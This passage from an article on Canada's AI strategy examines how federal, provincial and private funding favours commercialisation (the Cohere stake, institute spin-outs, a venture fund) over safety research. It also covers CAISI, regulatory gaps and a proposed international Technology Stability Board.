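The strategy promises the three national institutes C$130 million for commercialisation, including support for researchers who found companies. This is 2.6 times CAISI's new money. The government writes that the institutes "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies". The funding could change the institutes themselves by giving professors a reason to choose a start-up over a study of rare failures.

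The strategy's targets have the same emphasis. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, but its list of outcomes has no comparable number for safety, such as a target for how many models CAISI tests each year. The document reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats low trust mostly as an obstacle to adoption, and proposes training, certification and new laws to overcome it.

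Ottawa's largest single AI commitment of the autumn went to Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses. On 29 October 2026 the government promised to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion, nearly 11 times its commitment to LawZero. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) calls this a commercial investment alongside Nvidia, Bell and other private investors. The size of the stake shows that the government is willing to take a financial risk on Cohere, but the two sums are not equivalent, because Ottawa could one day sell its shares at a profit and does not expect LawZero's money back.

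Solomon defended this approach in BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026). He said Canada kept paying to develop companies that then moved their inventions and head offices abroad, and that the government wanted to stop this. Taxpayers will probably not learn more about the terms of the Cohere deal, however, so they might never know whether Ottawa attached conditions to its investment, such as outside safety tests.

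The government's main reply is that safety and adoption depend on each other. The strategy says trust "is not a brake on innovation". Régis told the 2025 webinar that people would not adopt AI they thought unsafe, and Papernot called safety a prerequisite for adoption. But in a June 2025 Canadian Press report on CKOM, Régis said she was worried about governments' general shift from safety towards adoption.

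The reply is convincing for harms that users can see, such as a hospital program that gives the wrong drug doses, but less so for loss of control, which buyers of AI have little commercial reason to ask about. If Ottawa funds safety research mainly to encourage adoption, the research that helps adoption least will be the easiest to cut.

The institutes welcomed the strategy. Mila's scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, said that linking the chairs with CAISI and Mila's safety studio would help Canada guide AI responsibly. Mila is well placed to know what researchers need, but it also receives some of the money.

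### Little regulation so far

When the strategy came out, Riehl reported that it gave few details on how Ottawa would protect privacy or regulate the AI industry. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that more would follow within weeks. The government partly kept this promise by introducing a privacy bill and an online safety bill that summer. Neither is a general law on AI safety, and Ottawa has not revived the AI bill that lapsed in 2025.

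This limits what research money can achieve. If a CAISI grant led to a reliable test for hidden aims, making every developer use it would still require a law.

The government's most ambitious idea is an international Technology Stability Board, which is under consideration, according to BetaKit's account of the 2026 budget. The board would judge how safe the most advanced models are and whether people can still control them. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. In December, Solomon called the need urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board would definitely be created. If it has no more power than the Financial Stability Board, it could only recommend that a country stop an unsafe release.

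### Provincial and private money

The provinces mostly support institutions rather than particular safety projects. Quebec helps fund Mila, Ontario helps fund the Vector Institute, and Alberta and Quebec also support CIFAR. This money pays for the staff and buildings that a professor needs to use a small federal grant, so counting only safety grants understates the provinces' contribution.

Ottawa also pays for related research through general university funding. In 2023 it awarded the Université de Montréal C$124.5 million for an IVADO-led programme on robust and responsible AI. The award covers subjects from health to the environment as well as safety, and nobody has published a clear breakdown of the money by subject.

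Private donors have been more willing than CAISI to fund work explicitly about catastrophic risk. They funded LawZero's launch and Bengio's leadership on safety at Mila. Donors can decide faster than a government and can support unpopular ideas. But much of this money comes from a few American foundations, so a change in one foundation's priorities could end a Canadian project.

Private money can also favour commercial work over safety research. In January 2026, Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched the Venture Scientist Fund, which aims to raise US$100 million for at least 55 start-ups from Canada's AI institutes. If it reaches that target, it will have more than 40 times what CIFAR awarded for safety research in 2025, and will use the money to turn the same researchers' ideas into companies.
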